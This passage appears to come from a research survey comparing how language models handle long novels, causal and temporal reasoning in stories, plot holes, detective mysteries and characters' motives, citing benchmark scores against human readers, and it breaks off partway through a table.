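A longer book usually has a more complicated plot, so a model could score low on long books because there are more words to read or because there are more events to connect. Researchers can separate the two causes by keeping the question the same and changing only the amount of text around the evidence.

Karpinska and colleagues asked models about single stories from four short-story collections, giving them either the story alone (about 21,000 tokens on average) or the whole collection (about 129,000). The extra stories were irrelevant to the questions, yet adding them lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by as much as 44.5 points. Scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less, but still substantially, and those for the Gemini models hardly fell. Length alone therefore harmed some models' performance in 2024, but it can't have been the whole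 problem, because every model also made many mistakes when given only the single story.

Fiction.liveBench applies the same idea to a wider range of lengths. It has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a site for amateur writers. Epoch AI explains that each story has several versions that all keep the key details, ranging from nearly the shortest possible text to the original. The questions depend on what characters know, the order of events, and facts that the story only implies.

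Models from 2025 did well on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark* reports scores from the benchmark's own leaderboard. At 128,000 tokens, o3 answered every question correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, a difference of about three answers out of 36. In a later version of the leaderboard, which The Decoder also reproduced, o3's score fell sharply at 192,000 tokens, while a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%. o3's score may have fallen because its context window of 200,000 tokens also has to hold its chain of thought, so a story of 192,000 tokens leaves very little space for reasoning.

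A year after Karpinska and colleagues' study, the best models could pick out the relevant parts of a story 128,000 tokens long, about the length of an average book in NoCha. This falls short of global reasoning over a novel. The shortened versions of a story keep everything a question needs, so the longer versions only add text that the model has to search through.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (2025) reports a much less encouraging result. Seven leading models had to summarize a novel's plot, describe its world and estimate how much time passes in the story, and none kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. These tasks grow with the text, because a longer text has more events to summarize and more days to add up. The two results are compatible if models had learned to find the information needed to answer a question about a long story before they could keep track of everything in it.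 The film synopses in Nayeem and colleagues' test also fit this explanation, because they were incomplete even though a film's subtitles are far shorter than a novel.

### Reading a novel or searching it

A model that can't reliably process a long book all at once might do better by searching it. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 103 novels, which average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. A language model wrote the questions from the novels and their encyclopedia pages. The researchers discarded every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book. This and other checks cut 11,584 questions to 1,124, and no model could answer more than 11.7% of those from memory.

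Twelve models each answered questions using the full novel, the three 512-token passages that a single search ranked as the best match, and up to eight searches of their own. When the novel fit in the context window, models scored on average 10.9 points higher with the full text than with the single search, and 4.4 points higher than with repeated searching. The best score any model reached by searching was 64.8%. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which can process a million tokens, all beat that score when given the full text.

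The same generation of models did better with whole novels, so PRELUDE's use of excerpts looks more like a handicap. Du and colleagues nonetheless conclude that most models struggled with very long texts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the exception. Their questions came partly from encyclopedia summaries, so they probably favor main events over the small details that NoCha's readers tended to use. In a check of 100 questions, 95 were fully correct, so even a perfect reader would lose a few points.

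A test can also cover a whole novel without requiring much interpretation. About 35% of the questions in NovelQA, an earlier test, need several pieces of evidence, but Karpinska and colleagues point out that many of these involve simple aggregation, such as counting how many times a character called Bran jumps off and runs. A model has to find every instance, but it doesn't have to infer anything the text leaves implicit. Failing would show that it missed or miscounted instances, which is a different weakness from not understanding what John's remark to Annie implies about 1966.

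### Are stories a special case?

*NoLiMa* (2025) suggests that models struggle to connect information in long texts even when there is no plot to follow. It is a needle-in-a-haystack test in which the question and the hidden sentence share almost no words. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a length at which 11 of the 13 models tested fell below half of their short-text scores.

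This test combines two possible reasons stories are hard, a missing premise and length. Neither alone gave the models much trouble. They could supply the fact about Dresden, and they could find a sentence that repeated the question's words. They failed when they had to recognize, among thousands of sentences, one whose relevance depended on something unstated. Readers of novels have to do this constantly, but so would readers of a long contract or a set of medical records.

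Models also lose accuracy on long chains of reasoning that have nothing to do with fiction. *LongReasonArena* (2025), a general test of long reasoning, reports that the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell by about the same number of points each time the number of steps a problem should take doubled. Accuracy also dropped sharply once the input exceeded roughly 100 tokens. An input of that length fits in any context window, so the cause must be the amount of work each problem requires. People also found the test hard.

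Models can fail to combine correct facts even when all the evidence fits on a few lines. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) studied multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*. One question was which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B, a small model, correctly worked out that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. It then wrongly answered *Please Give* instead of *Moonstruck*.

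The study calls this the local–global gap, meaning that every step of the reasoning has support but the steps together do not establish the answer. Annotators examined 2,598 responses from three models and found 313 in which the reasoning did not address the question or did not lead to the answer. In 145 of those (46%), every individual step was sound.

NoCha uses "global" to describe evidence scattered over a book, whereas Chu and colleagues use it to describe whether an argument as a whole answers the question, so the two studies don't necessarily expose the same weakness. Of the 145 cases, 69 resembled the *Moonstruck* mistake, in which the model reached the right conclusion and then gave a different answer. In another 51, the model pursued the wrong question. The other 25, in which it stopped before establishing the answer, are the closest equivalent to overlooking a connection in a plot.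 The study shows that checking each step separately doesn't guarantee a sound answer, in a story or anywhere else. But the cases made up less than 6% of all responses, and the largest of the three models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the study doesn't show that leading models often make this mistake.

Invented settings may also add to the difficulty. On NoCha, the six closed models averaged 56.4% on historical novels, 46.8% on contemporary ones and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and science fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use their knowledge of the real world when a novel is set in it, whereas the rules of an invented world appear only in the book. Length doesn't explain the ranking, because the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. The claims about speculative fiction may have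 been harder, since different readers wrote them about different books. But if Karpinska and colleagues are right, a model reading a fantasy novel has to pick up from scattered hints the kind of background fact that NoLiMa's models already had about Dresden, and then apply it much later in the book.

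## Can models follow cause, time and evidence within a story?

Length and scattered evidence can't account for every mistake, because 2024 models also misjudged what caused what in stories of a few sentences. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) started with chains of events in which each event causes the next, such as an art exhibition that leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. A language model then turned each chain into a story by writing a sentence for each link. Because the researchers knew the chain, they knew whether any event had caused any other, directly or indirectly.

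Each sentence in these stories states outright that one thing led to another. When team members who hadn't seen the chains tried to reconstruct them from 100 stories, they got 98 right. The study therefore largely avoids missing premises and disputed answers. Most of the stories are also short. The results below are for GPT-4o, though the team also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model.

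### Telling events in reverse

One of the chains is bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger. In simplified form, a story can tell it in either direction.

| Order | Story |
|---|---|
| Forward | Her bankruptcy gave her bad credit. The bad credit led to a rejection. The rejection made her angry. |
| Reverse | Her anger came from a rejection. The rejection came from her bad credit. The bad credit came from her bankruptcy. |

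The two versions describe the same events and are equally explicit. GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reversed ones, where it often treated the event mentioned first as the cause. That rule is reasonable because storytellers usually put causes first, but in a reversed story with four events it gets the direction of all six pairs wrong. A model that relied on it would answer that the bankruptcy did not cause the anger and that the anger caused the bad credit.

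Accuracy also fell as the chains grew longer, mostly in stories where a shortcut led to the wrong answer. Yamin and colleagues plot these results without stating exact values. Giving one event several effects, or several causes, lowered accuracy much less than reversing the order did.

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step made little difference on the reversed stories, and neither did giving it worked examples, even though one of them told its events in reverse. It did better when it was asked to write out the whole causal chain, a simple kind of causal graph, and the answer was then read off the chain. For the reversed story above, the first sentence gives rejection → anger, the second puts bad credit before rejection, and the third puts bankruptcy before bad credit. To write the chain, the model has to place every event, and any order that starts with anger would contradict the first sentence.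 If it instead reasons step by step about only bankruptcy and anger, it can skip the events between them.

With this method, GPT-4o did as well on reversed stories as on forward ones. But when the researchers gave the model its own chain along with the story and asked again, the improvement disappeared. Evidently, GPT-4o can work out the right order and still fail to use it.

Part of the chain's advantage may come from the instructions. In the tests with real-world causes, the prompt listed the events and described them as a single chain. This rules out the answer that two events are unrelated, which a direct question leaves open. Drawing a graph also didn't significantly help with real-world stories whose events branched or converged. But the prompt didn't reveal which way the chain ran, so the instructions alone don't explain the success on reversed stories.

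### When a story contradicts common knowledge

In another of the stories, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, the lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and the cheerfulness sharpens her mind. The stressful job leads to her happiness in the story, although in life it usually wouldn't.

The researchers measured how often GPT-4o relied on general knowledge instead of the story. They took causal chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims drawn from the web, and separately asked GPT-4o which links would be unusual in the real world. The model then answered questions about stories with those links and stories with only ordinary ones. GPT-4o wrote some of the stories, and the researchers assembled others from sentences on web pages.

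| Stories | Link fits the model's general knowledge? | Plain question (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Causal chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | Yes | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o | No | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Assembled from web pages | Yes | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Assembled from web pages | No | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Chain of thought narrowed a gap of more than 30 points by about six. The model still used the story to some extent, because a model that relied only on general knowledge would have rejected every unusual link and scored close to zero on those links.

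The web-page stories are weaker evidence than the others because their sentences often don't belong together. In one version of the bankruptcy chain, the angry person is a workplace bully whom others have rejected, and the rejection that follows is a lender turning down a loan. The answer key still connects the bankruptcy to the anger, so a model that answers "no" may have read the story correctly. The 33-point gap in the stories GPT-4o wrote is more convincing, because the model wrote each sentence to follow from the one before.

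This weakness may also have contributed to models' low NoCha scores on fantasy and science fiction.

### Finished and unfinished events

Readers also have to track which events are over. English verbs help with this through grammatical aspect, the difference between "Lena ran down the stairs" and "Lena was running down the stairs". The first presents the event as finished and the second as still in progress. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, 16 short stories that linguists had already tested on people. Each story had two versions that differed only in one verb, and the instructions were worded in 30 ways.

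The models then judged a short statement about the result. They could answer "true", "false", "both" or "can't decide".

| Verb in the story | Statement | Expected answer | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88 | 88 |
| ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89 | 93 |
| was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35 | 61 |
| was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18 | 71 |

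The models were about as good as people when the event was finished, but they usually treated an unfinished event as finished too. The expected answers in the last two rows are debatable, because "was running" leaves open whether Lena got there, and a strict reader might answer "can't decide". But the models gave an answer other than "true" or "false" only 9% of the time, so strictness doesn't explain their low scores. Accuracy on unfinished events stayed low when the researchers removed the story and left only the sentence, so the difficulty isn't specific to stories.

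Aspect also affects what readers see as a cause. In one story, Rob is washing the dishes while Alisha waters the plants and arranges flowers in a vase. Several sentences later there is a loud noise. If Rob "was washing" the dishes, he could have dropped one, but if he "washed" them, the vase is a more likely cause. People blamed the dishes more often when the story said "was washing", and so did the models, though most models blamed them less often than people did. The larger models came closest to people.

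About a third of people still blamed the dishes when Rob had finished washing them, and the models did this much less often. de Langis and colleagues see this as evidence that people interpret stories more flexibly than models do. It could equally mean that the models relied more on the verb, though that would be hard to reconcile with their poor results in the table. No model did best on every test, so it is hard to judge from any single test how well a model understands time in stories.

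### Plot holes

A reader who keeps track of what has happened should notice when a story contradicts itself. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this with a benchmark called FlawedFictions, which they made by damaging old fairy tales, myths and other short stories in a controlled way:

1. A language model divides a story into three acts and lists facts that the first act establishes.
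2. For a fact of moderate importance to the plot, a model rewrites the story as if that fact were false.
3. The first act of the original, joined to the second and third acts of the rewritten version, makes the damaged story.
4. A model checks whether the changed lines really contradict the first act, and then at least three people check as well.

Suppose the fact is that Anton, the ferryman who can't read, has a son. In the damaged story, Anton would put his son's letter in his coat in the second sentence, but in the last sentence he would stand at the school door with eleven letters from his only child, a daughter.

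The human checkers accepted about 70% of the damaged stories, which left 207, and the researchers added 207 undamaged ones. The stories average 731 words, so every model could read them whole. A model must decide whether a story has a plot hole. For a stricter score, it must also point to the lines that contain the error and the lines they contradict. A program that always answers "no plot hole" gets 50% on both measures.

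| Reader | Plot hole or not (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 | 55 |
| o1, low effort | 71 | 65 |
| o1, high effort | 69 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 64 | 58 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 55 | 52 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 |

The human score comes from nine undergraduates studying English, who read a sample of 50 stories. By early 2025 the best model was therefore level with fairly skilled readers, although neither did very well. People mostly overlooked details, while models reported contradictions that weren't there. A model might flag a character's bluff as a contradiction, or magic in a fairy tale as an error. In one story a character vows not to try on any suit more than once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction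 when he tries on several.

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning brings little benefit. That is true of o1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's strict score rose by 11 points with extended thinking. At high effort, o3-mini wrote more than five times as much reasoning as at low effort, and it got better at saying whether a story had a hole but worse on the strict score. The difference between its two scores, which is the share of stories in which it rightly reported a hole but pointed to the wrong place, rose from 3% to 16%. More reasoning apparently led it to find more faults, but often not the real one. The researchers noticed that reasoning models tended to keep building on a mistaken suspicion.

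A second set contains 200 fairy tales of 1,200 to 4,000 words, on average about four times as long as the stories in the first set. The best strict score was 53%, achieved by both o1 and GPT-4 Turbo, while always answering "no plot hole" would have scored 51%. At high effort, o3-mini scored 7%. About half the stories had no plot hole, and a model got credit for answering that they had none. To score so low, o3-mini must have reported plot holes in more than four in five of those stories.

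These stories are much shorter than a novel, but the difficulty of checking consistency grows faster than length. Any two sentences can contradict each other, so a story of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs to compare, and one of 400 sentences contains 79,800. Comparing each pair in isolation isn't enough, either. A program that did so scored 4% on the shorter stories, because many sentences that look contradictory on their own are compatible in context. The researchers had no human scores for the longer stories, so it is unclear how much of the drop people would share. The scores also cover only what the models wrote, and the models' internal states may register an incoherence that their answers don't mention.

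### Plot holes in stories that models write

Ahuja and colleagues then ran their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second prompt to double-check its findings, on model-written stories. It flagged plot holes in 31% of the original fairy tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries of them, and the rates for other models' summaries were higher still. When models retold old stories in a modern setting, the rate rose from 14% in the originals to 27% in Claude 3.5 Haiku's retellings and 53% in GPT-4o mini's.

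Some of these plot holes are clearly real. In one fairy tale, a dragon's brothers wake him partway through a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. A summary left out the waking, so the dragon is still asleep when he chases the prince. In the modern retellings, models sometimes kept a talking horse without explaining why the characters find it normal.

The size of the increase is less certain. The detector was wrong on a quarter of the short stories in the benchmark and two-fifths of the long ones, and the short summaries were compared with long originals. The retellings are a fairer comparison because their originals were also short.

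### Mysteries with one solution

To solve a detective story, a reader has to do all of this at once, working out what happened, when and why while the author tries to prevent it. Detective stories also usually have one solution, which makes answers easy to grade.

An early test, *True Detective* (2023), used multiple-choice puzzles of about 1,200 words from a website. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) report in *Watson & Holmes* that GPT-4 solved 38% of the puzzles, while people on the website solved 40% to 60%. Nothing is known about who those people were. MuSR, another early test, included murder mysteries that a model had written to fixed templates, so they lacked much of the variety of real fiction.

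*WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) tested whether models could name the culprit after reading a published mystery. The mysteries were out of copyright and included stories by Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. GPT-4 Turbo was right 83.5% of the time, GPT-4o 82.7% and GPT-4o mini 74.1%.

Such famous stories were very likely in the models' training data, so Gupta also changed the characters' names. Some versions swapped the names among the characters, and others used the names of Harry Potter characters or film stars. Swapping lowered accuracy noticeably. The paper is inconsistent about the famous names. Gupta attributes the decline to them in the abstract, but reports in the results section that accuracy was higher with famous names than with swapped ones.

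As with the fables, a model can still recognize a famous plot when the characters are renamed. If it has learned that the culprit in Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze" is the racehorse's trainer, it can give the trainer's new name. A more basic problem is that the models read full texts, and Gupta doesn't mention removing the detective's explanation at the end. A model might have needed only to find the solution, not work it out. There is no human score for comparison.

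Some classic mysteries also can't be solved from their clues. In *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026) describe what a good mystery needs as "fair play", which means that the clues support the solution but the reader still has a real chance of being fooled. They compare imaginary readers of different ability. A gullible reader follows the most obvious clue, and a brilliant reader draws everything from the clues that they contain. For any reader, they prove that

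surprise + clue effectiveness ≤ intelligence gap

Surprise here measures how much further the reader's beliefs are from the true culprit than if they knew nothing. Clue effectiveness is how much the brilliant reader has learned from the clues, and the intelligence gap is how much less the reader in question has learned from them. Someone who reads as well as the brilliant reader therefore can't be badly misled by a fair story. Authors depend on readers who miss things at first and see them in hindsight.

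In three of six Sherlock Holmes stories, human readers gained no meaningful advantage over a simulated gullible reader before the solution appeared. None of the five Hercule Poirot stories had this problem. A model that names the right culprit in such an unfair story has probably memorized the answer, read the ending or guessed. Fair mysteries are also hard for models to write. By a similar measure, four of GPT-4o's ten stories gave a capable reader too little advantage over a gullible one.

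### A detective game with human players

Leelawat and Griffin avoided most of these problems by using a board game, *Watson & Holmes*, whose cases are sold only on paper. They used 11 cases averaging 2,900 words. The player reads an introduction and a list of questions, then visits about 15 locations in any order and answers the questions again after each one. Answers earn from 0 to 3 points. The overall score is the average of the final score and a "progressive" score. The progressive score is the average of the scores from every stage, so it rewards solving the case early.

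Five computer science students were paid to play, with a bonus for the best score on each case. They typically took about an hour per case.

| Player | Progressive | Final | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 |
| Best student | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.47 | 2.14 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 |
| Average student | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
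| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.10 |

According to Leelawat and Griffin, the best models rose from the lowest quarter of human performance to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. They attribute around half of the rise to steady progress between releases and the rest to the introduction of reasoning models. Making a reasoning model reason more added almost nothing. GPT-5 scored 2.10 at its normal reasoning setting and 2.11 at its high one.

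The researchers estimated percentiles from only five students, so the estimates are imprecise. They put GPT-5 at the 98th percentile, with a 95% confidence interval from the 86th to the 100th, and GPT-4.1 at the 53rd, with an interval from 0 to the 91st. The data support the conclusion that GPT-5 beat a typical student, but the interval for GPT-4.1 is too wide to conclude that it equaled one.

Most of GPT-5's lead over the best student came from early answers. At the end of a case, with all the evidence available, it was ahead by only 0.11 points out of 3. It already led the average student after the introduction, before either had visited a location, so this early lead can't come from connecting clues between locations. It may come partly from knowing how detective stories tend to go, which Wagner and colleagues treat as separate from reasoning about the clues. Experienced human readers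 use such knowledge too.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both did worse relative to the students as cases got longer, although the longest had only about 4,000 words. The range of lengths was narrow and the GPT-5 result is barely statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with the plot-hole results.

### Finding clues and naming culprits

Newer models did much worse on two mysteries written for *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026). Professional authors planned the important clues before writing the stories, then disguised those clues. A model had to pick out the sentences that mattered and name everyone who took part in the crime, without being told how many people to name.

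One clue concerns Geng Baishun, who limps on his left leg after a fight and walks with a crutch under his left arm. People with an injured leg normally hold a single crutch on the opposite side, so the limp may be fake. The story draws no attention to this. In August 2026, eight models read the story five times each, producing 37 usable answers. Only six picked the sentence about the crutch, and all six correctly named Geng Baishun as one of the culprits.

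However, finding more clues did not always mean naming more culprits. One answer from Kimi K3 found 10 of the 20 key sentences, more than any other answer, but named five innocent people and no culprits. In the other story, GPT-5.6 Sol found the most clues on average but named the fewest culprits, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the fewest clues and named the most culprits.

In 31 of the 37 answers about the crutch story, the models accused the same three innocent people, and in 16 of those they accused no one else. Zou and Xu suggest that the models accept a plausible theory without looking for evidence against it. The models' choices support this. They chose a sentence that casts suspicion on a character 25 times but never chose the neighboring sentence that gives that character an alibi. The alibi is weak, though, since it covers the character only "most of the time".

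Part of the agreement has a simpler explanation. The story also looks back at an earlier death, and the question didn't specify which deaths it meant. Two of the three "innocent" people, the narrator's father and Director Huang, are correct answers in the first story, which is about that earlier death. Some models discussed both cases. Only the third, Jia Changgeng, is clearly a red herring, and 13 of the 15 answers that named at least one real culprit also named him.

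The first story's answer key is also open to dispute. It lists the narrator as a participant in the death because he unknowingly helped cause it. None of the 30 answers named him, and one model described him as an innocent tool. This mismatch is more a disagreement about the word "participant" than a failure to follow the plot.

Thousands of people have played the two stories as online games, but Zou and Xu had not yet analyzed the players' answers. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the models made errors because they are easily misled or because the stories are written well enough to mislead people too.

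### Does a definite answer help?

None of these studies compared questions with and without one correct answer about the same story, so the evidence is indirect. It doesn't suggest that having a definite answer is enough for models to do well. Reversed causal stories, plot holes and the paired claims about new novels all have answers that people can check, and models from 2024 and early 2025 did badly on many of them. The two WORTH stories had an official solution, and the models from 2026 mostly missed it.

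The main difference between the detective game and the other two tests, WORTH and the plot-hole test, may be how much guidance the question gives. In the game's tutorial case, the player must work out exactly how John Bont died. That directs attention to the foam around his mouth, the small wound in his chest and the purchase of strychnine, which together suggest an injection. To find a plot hole, by contrast, a model has to check whether any part of the story conflicts with another, and in WORTH it has to identify which sentences are evidence. GPT-5 likewise did much better on the allegory test when told to look for history.

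The tests differ in too many other ways to prove this, including their models, languages and scoring. Zou and Xu have proposed checking it more directly by marking the key sentences in the same stories and seeing whether the models then name the right people. Correct answers would mean the models had failed to notice clues, such as a crutch being on the wrong side, while wrong answers would mean they couldn't work out what the clues meant.

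## Can models work out why characters act as they do?

A detective story can establish who fired the gun, but it often leaves room for disagreement about why. Readers have to infer motives from behavior, and the same act often fits several motives. Later events can change which one is most likely.

Suppose that in a story, Ines hides her brother's car keys on the morning of his job interview. Most readers would suspect spite. If they then learn that he has been drinking all night, they would think it more likely that she is protecting him.

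Some made-up numbers show how the reversal works. At first, a reader considers spite four times as likely as protection. If Ines acted out of spite, the drinking is a coincidence, with perhaps a 5% chance. If she acted to protect him, something of the kind was to be expected, with perhaps a 60% chance. The new odds of spite against protection are

4 × (0.05 / 0.60) = 1/3

Protection is now three times as likely as spite, although Ines has done nothing new. If a later chapter revealed that she had bought him the drinks, the odds would shift back toward spite.

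To follow this story, a model has to know what people commonly want, and it has to revise its reading when the evidence changes.

### Motives in single scenarios

*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests models' knowledge of what people commonly want. It gave 29 models 200 scenarios, each about a paragraph long, with three questions per scenario and six options per question.

| Question type | What the model reads | What it has to infer | Correct answer |
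|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Carter gives up rest to prepare a keynote speech and seems tense | Why she prepares so carefully | She fears the talk won't meet the audience's standards |
| Behavior | She wants to balance career and family, and gets a job offer abroad while her disabled brother needs her | What she will do | Propose an arrangement that allows for both |
| Motive and behavior | She returns from a year away to a backlog of work and a chronically ill brother | What she will do, and why | Delegate work to her team, to balance her duties |

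A model got credit for a scenario only if it answered all three questions correctly. GPT-4o scored highest, at 80.9%, followed by Qwen2.5-72B at 78.6%. GPT-3.5 scored 50.6%. Yong and colleagues conclude that even the most advanced models fall short of human-like reasoning about motives.

The strict scoring makes the gap look larger than it is. On single questions, GPT-4o was right about 94% of the time on motives, 92% on behavior and 93% on the two combined. A model that is right 93% of the time gets three questions in a row right about 80% of the time (0.93³), which is almost exactly GPT-4o's strict score.

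No people took a comparable test, but five annotators checked each question, and their combined verdict matched the prepared answer 93% of the time. The researchers then used these verdicts to correct questions, so the group would score close to 100% on the final version, though a single annotator would not. At least four of the five agreed on only 82.5% of the questions, which implies that the average annotator agreed with the group on between 76% and 93% of them. GPT-4o may therefore be about as good at these questions as one ordinary person.

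Some of GPT-4o's mistakes are also debatable. In one scenario, a country musician with deep roots in her community tours Texas barbecue restaurants and listens to local stories. The correct answer is that she will write a ballad about it, but GPT-4o expected her to organize a fundraising concert. Yong and colleagues call this overly idealistic, because nothing suggests that she wants to raise money. The ballad fits slightly better, but a reasonable person could choose the concert.

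Yong and colleagues classified the motives using Abraham Maslow's 1943 psychological theory, the hierarchy of needs. Ten of the stronger models averaged 79% on physiological needs such as food and sleep, 77% on safety, 68% on love and belonging, 70% on esteem and 77% on self-actualization, the wish to fulfill one's potential. They suggest that the models scored lowest on love and belonging because writers usually leave such feelings implicit, but they didn't test this explanation, and the models scored nearly as low on esteem.

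Asking for a chain of thought lowered most models' scores, including GPT-4o's, which fell from 80.9% to 76.3%. Yong and colleagues think the extra reasoning led the models to abandon the answer that most people find obvious.

### Motives that change as the story goes on

A single scenario gives a model no new evidence that would require it to revise its answer. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify a character's motive at several points in each of 1,000 stories told in pictures and text. At each point, the model sees only what has happened so far.

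In one story, Debbie is at a formal dinner when her companion Oliver starts checking his phone. Left with nobody to talk to, she reaches for a phone too. At this point, the correct answer for her motive is curiosity. Two images later, the screen shows a photograph of several people, and the correct answer becomes a wish to feel close to her loved ones while isolated at the dinner.

The reversal is a little artificial. Many readers would suspect loneliness as soon as Oliver looked away, but none of the four options for the earlier question mentions it. The later question also has new options, so a model can answer it correctly by reading the story afresh, without revising anything.

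Chung and colleagues labeled each motive using two theories: Maslow's hierarchy, expanded to eight needs, and psychologist Steven Reiss's list of 16 basic desires, which makes finer distinctions, such as between status and power. For each theory, the model chose once from the general labels and once from descriptions written for the story. Because an act can have several correct motives, answers were scored by exact match, which requires the whole set to be correct, and by F1, which gives partial credit. The table compares three graduate students with the best of eight models on each measure.

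| Task | People, exact match (%) | Best model, exact match (%) | People, F1 | Best model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow, general labels | 70.6 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 63.3 |
| Maslow, story descriptions | 78.6 | 52.9 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Reiss, general labels | 60.7 | 38.3 | 74.2 | 48.3 |
| Reiss, story descriptions | 63.9 | 30.7 | 72.9 | 46.0 |

People did much better on every task. Their lead may be somewhat overstated, because the three students who took the test and the three who wrote the answer key were all computer scientists, who may interpret things in similar ways. The models were mostly small or fast ones from 2024 and 2025, such as o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the gap could be smaller for the leading models of late 2026. When the researchers replaced the images with captions, Grok 4.1 Fast's F1 fell only from 55.0 to 54.0, so trouble reading images isn't the main cause of the gap.

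Story length had a fairly small effect. Most models did better on medium stories (six to nine images) than on short ones (up to five), then slightly worse on longer ones. Some extra context apparently helped, but too much slightly lowered scores. Gemini 3 Flash's exact-match score was 31.6% on short stories, 38.0% on medium ones and 37.0% on longer ones. The decline became steadier only beyond 13 images.

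Chung and colleagues also report that no model answered every question correctly in more than 0.8% of the stories. This measure is too strict to show much about whether a model loses track of a character, because a story has about 16 questions on average. Someone who got each question right 68% of the time, roughly the students' average, would answer all 16 correctly only about 0.2% of the time if the mistakes were independent.

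Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly added a motive nearly three times as often as they missed one. Chung and colleagues attribute this to a failure to drop earlier interpretations when new evidence arrives. But a model that tends to select too many answers would make the same mistakes, even in a story that gives no reason to revise an earlier interpretation.

The models did best on motives that one scene can reveal, such as eating, safety and romance, with F1 scores between 50 and 60. They scored only 20 to 30 on status, independence and self-actualization, which usually depend on a character's long-term aims. This only partly agrees with Yong and colleagues, whose models did about as well on self-actualization as on safety, and worst on love and belonging. A kiss in a picture makes romance easy to identify, and a written profile can state a character's ambitions. How hard a motive is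 to identify seems to depend more on how openly the story shows it than on which need it serves.

### Knowing a character's past

People often understand a friend's behavior because they have known the friend for years, and novels give readers a similar advantage. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage in *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind* with CharToM, a set of 1,035 questions about characters in 20 classic novels. The questions test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. They came from notes readers wrote in online reading apps, and each concerns what a character believes, intends, feels or wants at a particular moment.

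Zhou and colleagues had eight graduate students answer multiple-choice questions about some of the books. The students did far better than GPT-4o on novels they had read, but only about as well on novels they hadn't. Longer passages raised the students' accuracy but made almost no difference to the models'.

The models had presumably seen all these classics in training, yet GPT-4o did no better than people who had not read the book. As in PRELUDE, where models judged invented backstories largely from memory, training on a book evidently isn't the same as understanding its characters. Part of the students' advantage may be hindsight, because the people who wrote the notes could have known how the novel ends, and readers who also know the ending are more likely to agree with them.

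Context did help GPT-4o avoid mistakes when it wrote its own answers in English, but only the nearby text made a difference. The rate at which the grader found fault with its answers on intentions fell from 70% with no added context to 59% with a moderate amount, and stayed there when the passage grew longer. On beliefs the rate fell from 66% to 51%. The answers covered about the same share of the expected points however long the passage was (roughly 34% to 36% on intentions). GPT-4o graded its own answers, so these figures are approximate.

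### A graph of what characters think

If models don't build up a picture of a character on their own, a program could do it for them. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvolvTrip*, tried this on LitCharToM, a set of 2,539 multiple-choice questions about characters in 20 classic books. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a segment of the plot with its dialogue, in which the characters' thoughts and actions are marked.
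2. It writes short statements that link a character to a belief, feeling, intention or desire, leaving out anything the character couldn't know.
3. The system stamps each statement with the number of the segment and links it to the same character's earlier statements.
4. When a new segment contradicts an old statement, GPT-4o updates it and records the change.

For Anton, the ferryman who can't read, the graph might contain "Anton desires to read his son's letter" for the second sentence and "Anton intends to go to school" for the fifth. The model being tested receives the relevant statements along with the plot. The table shows the model's accuracy with and without these statements, and with and without summaries of the earlier plot.

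| Model | Current plot (%) | Current plot and graph (%) | Current and earlier plot (%) | Current and earlier plot and graph (%) |
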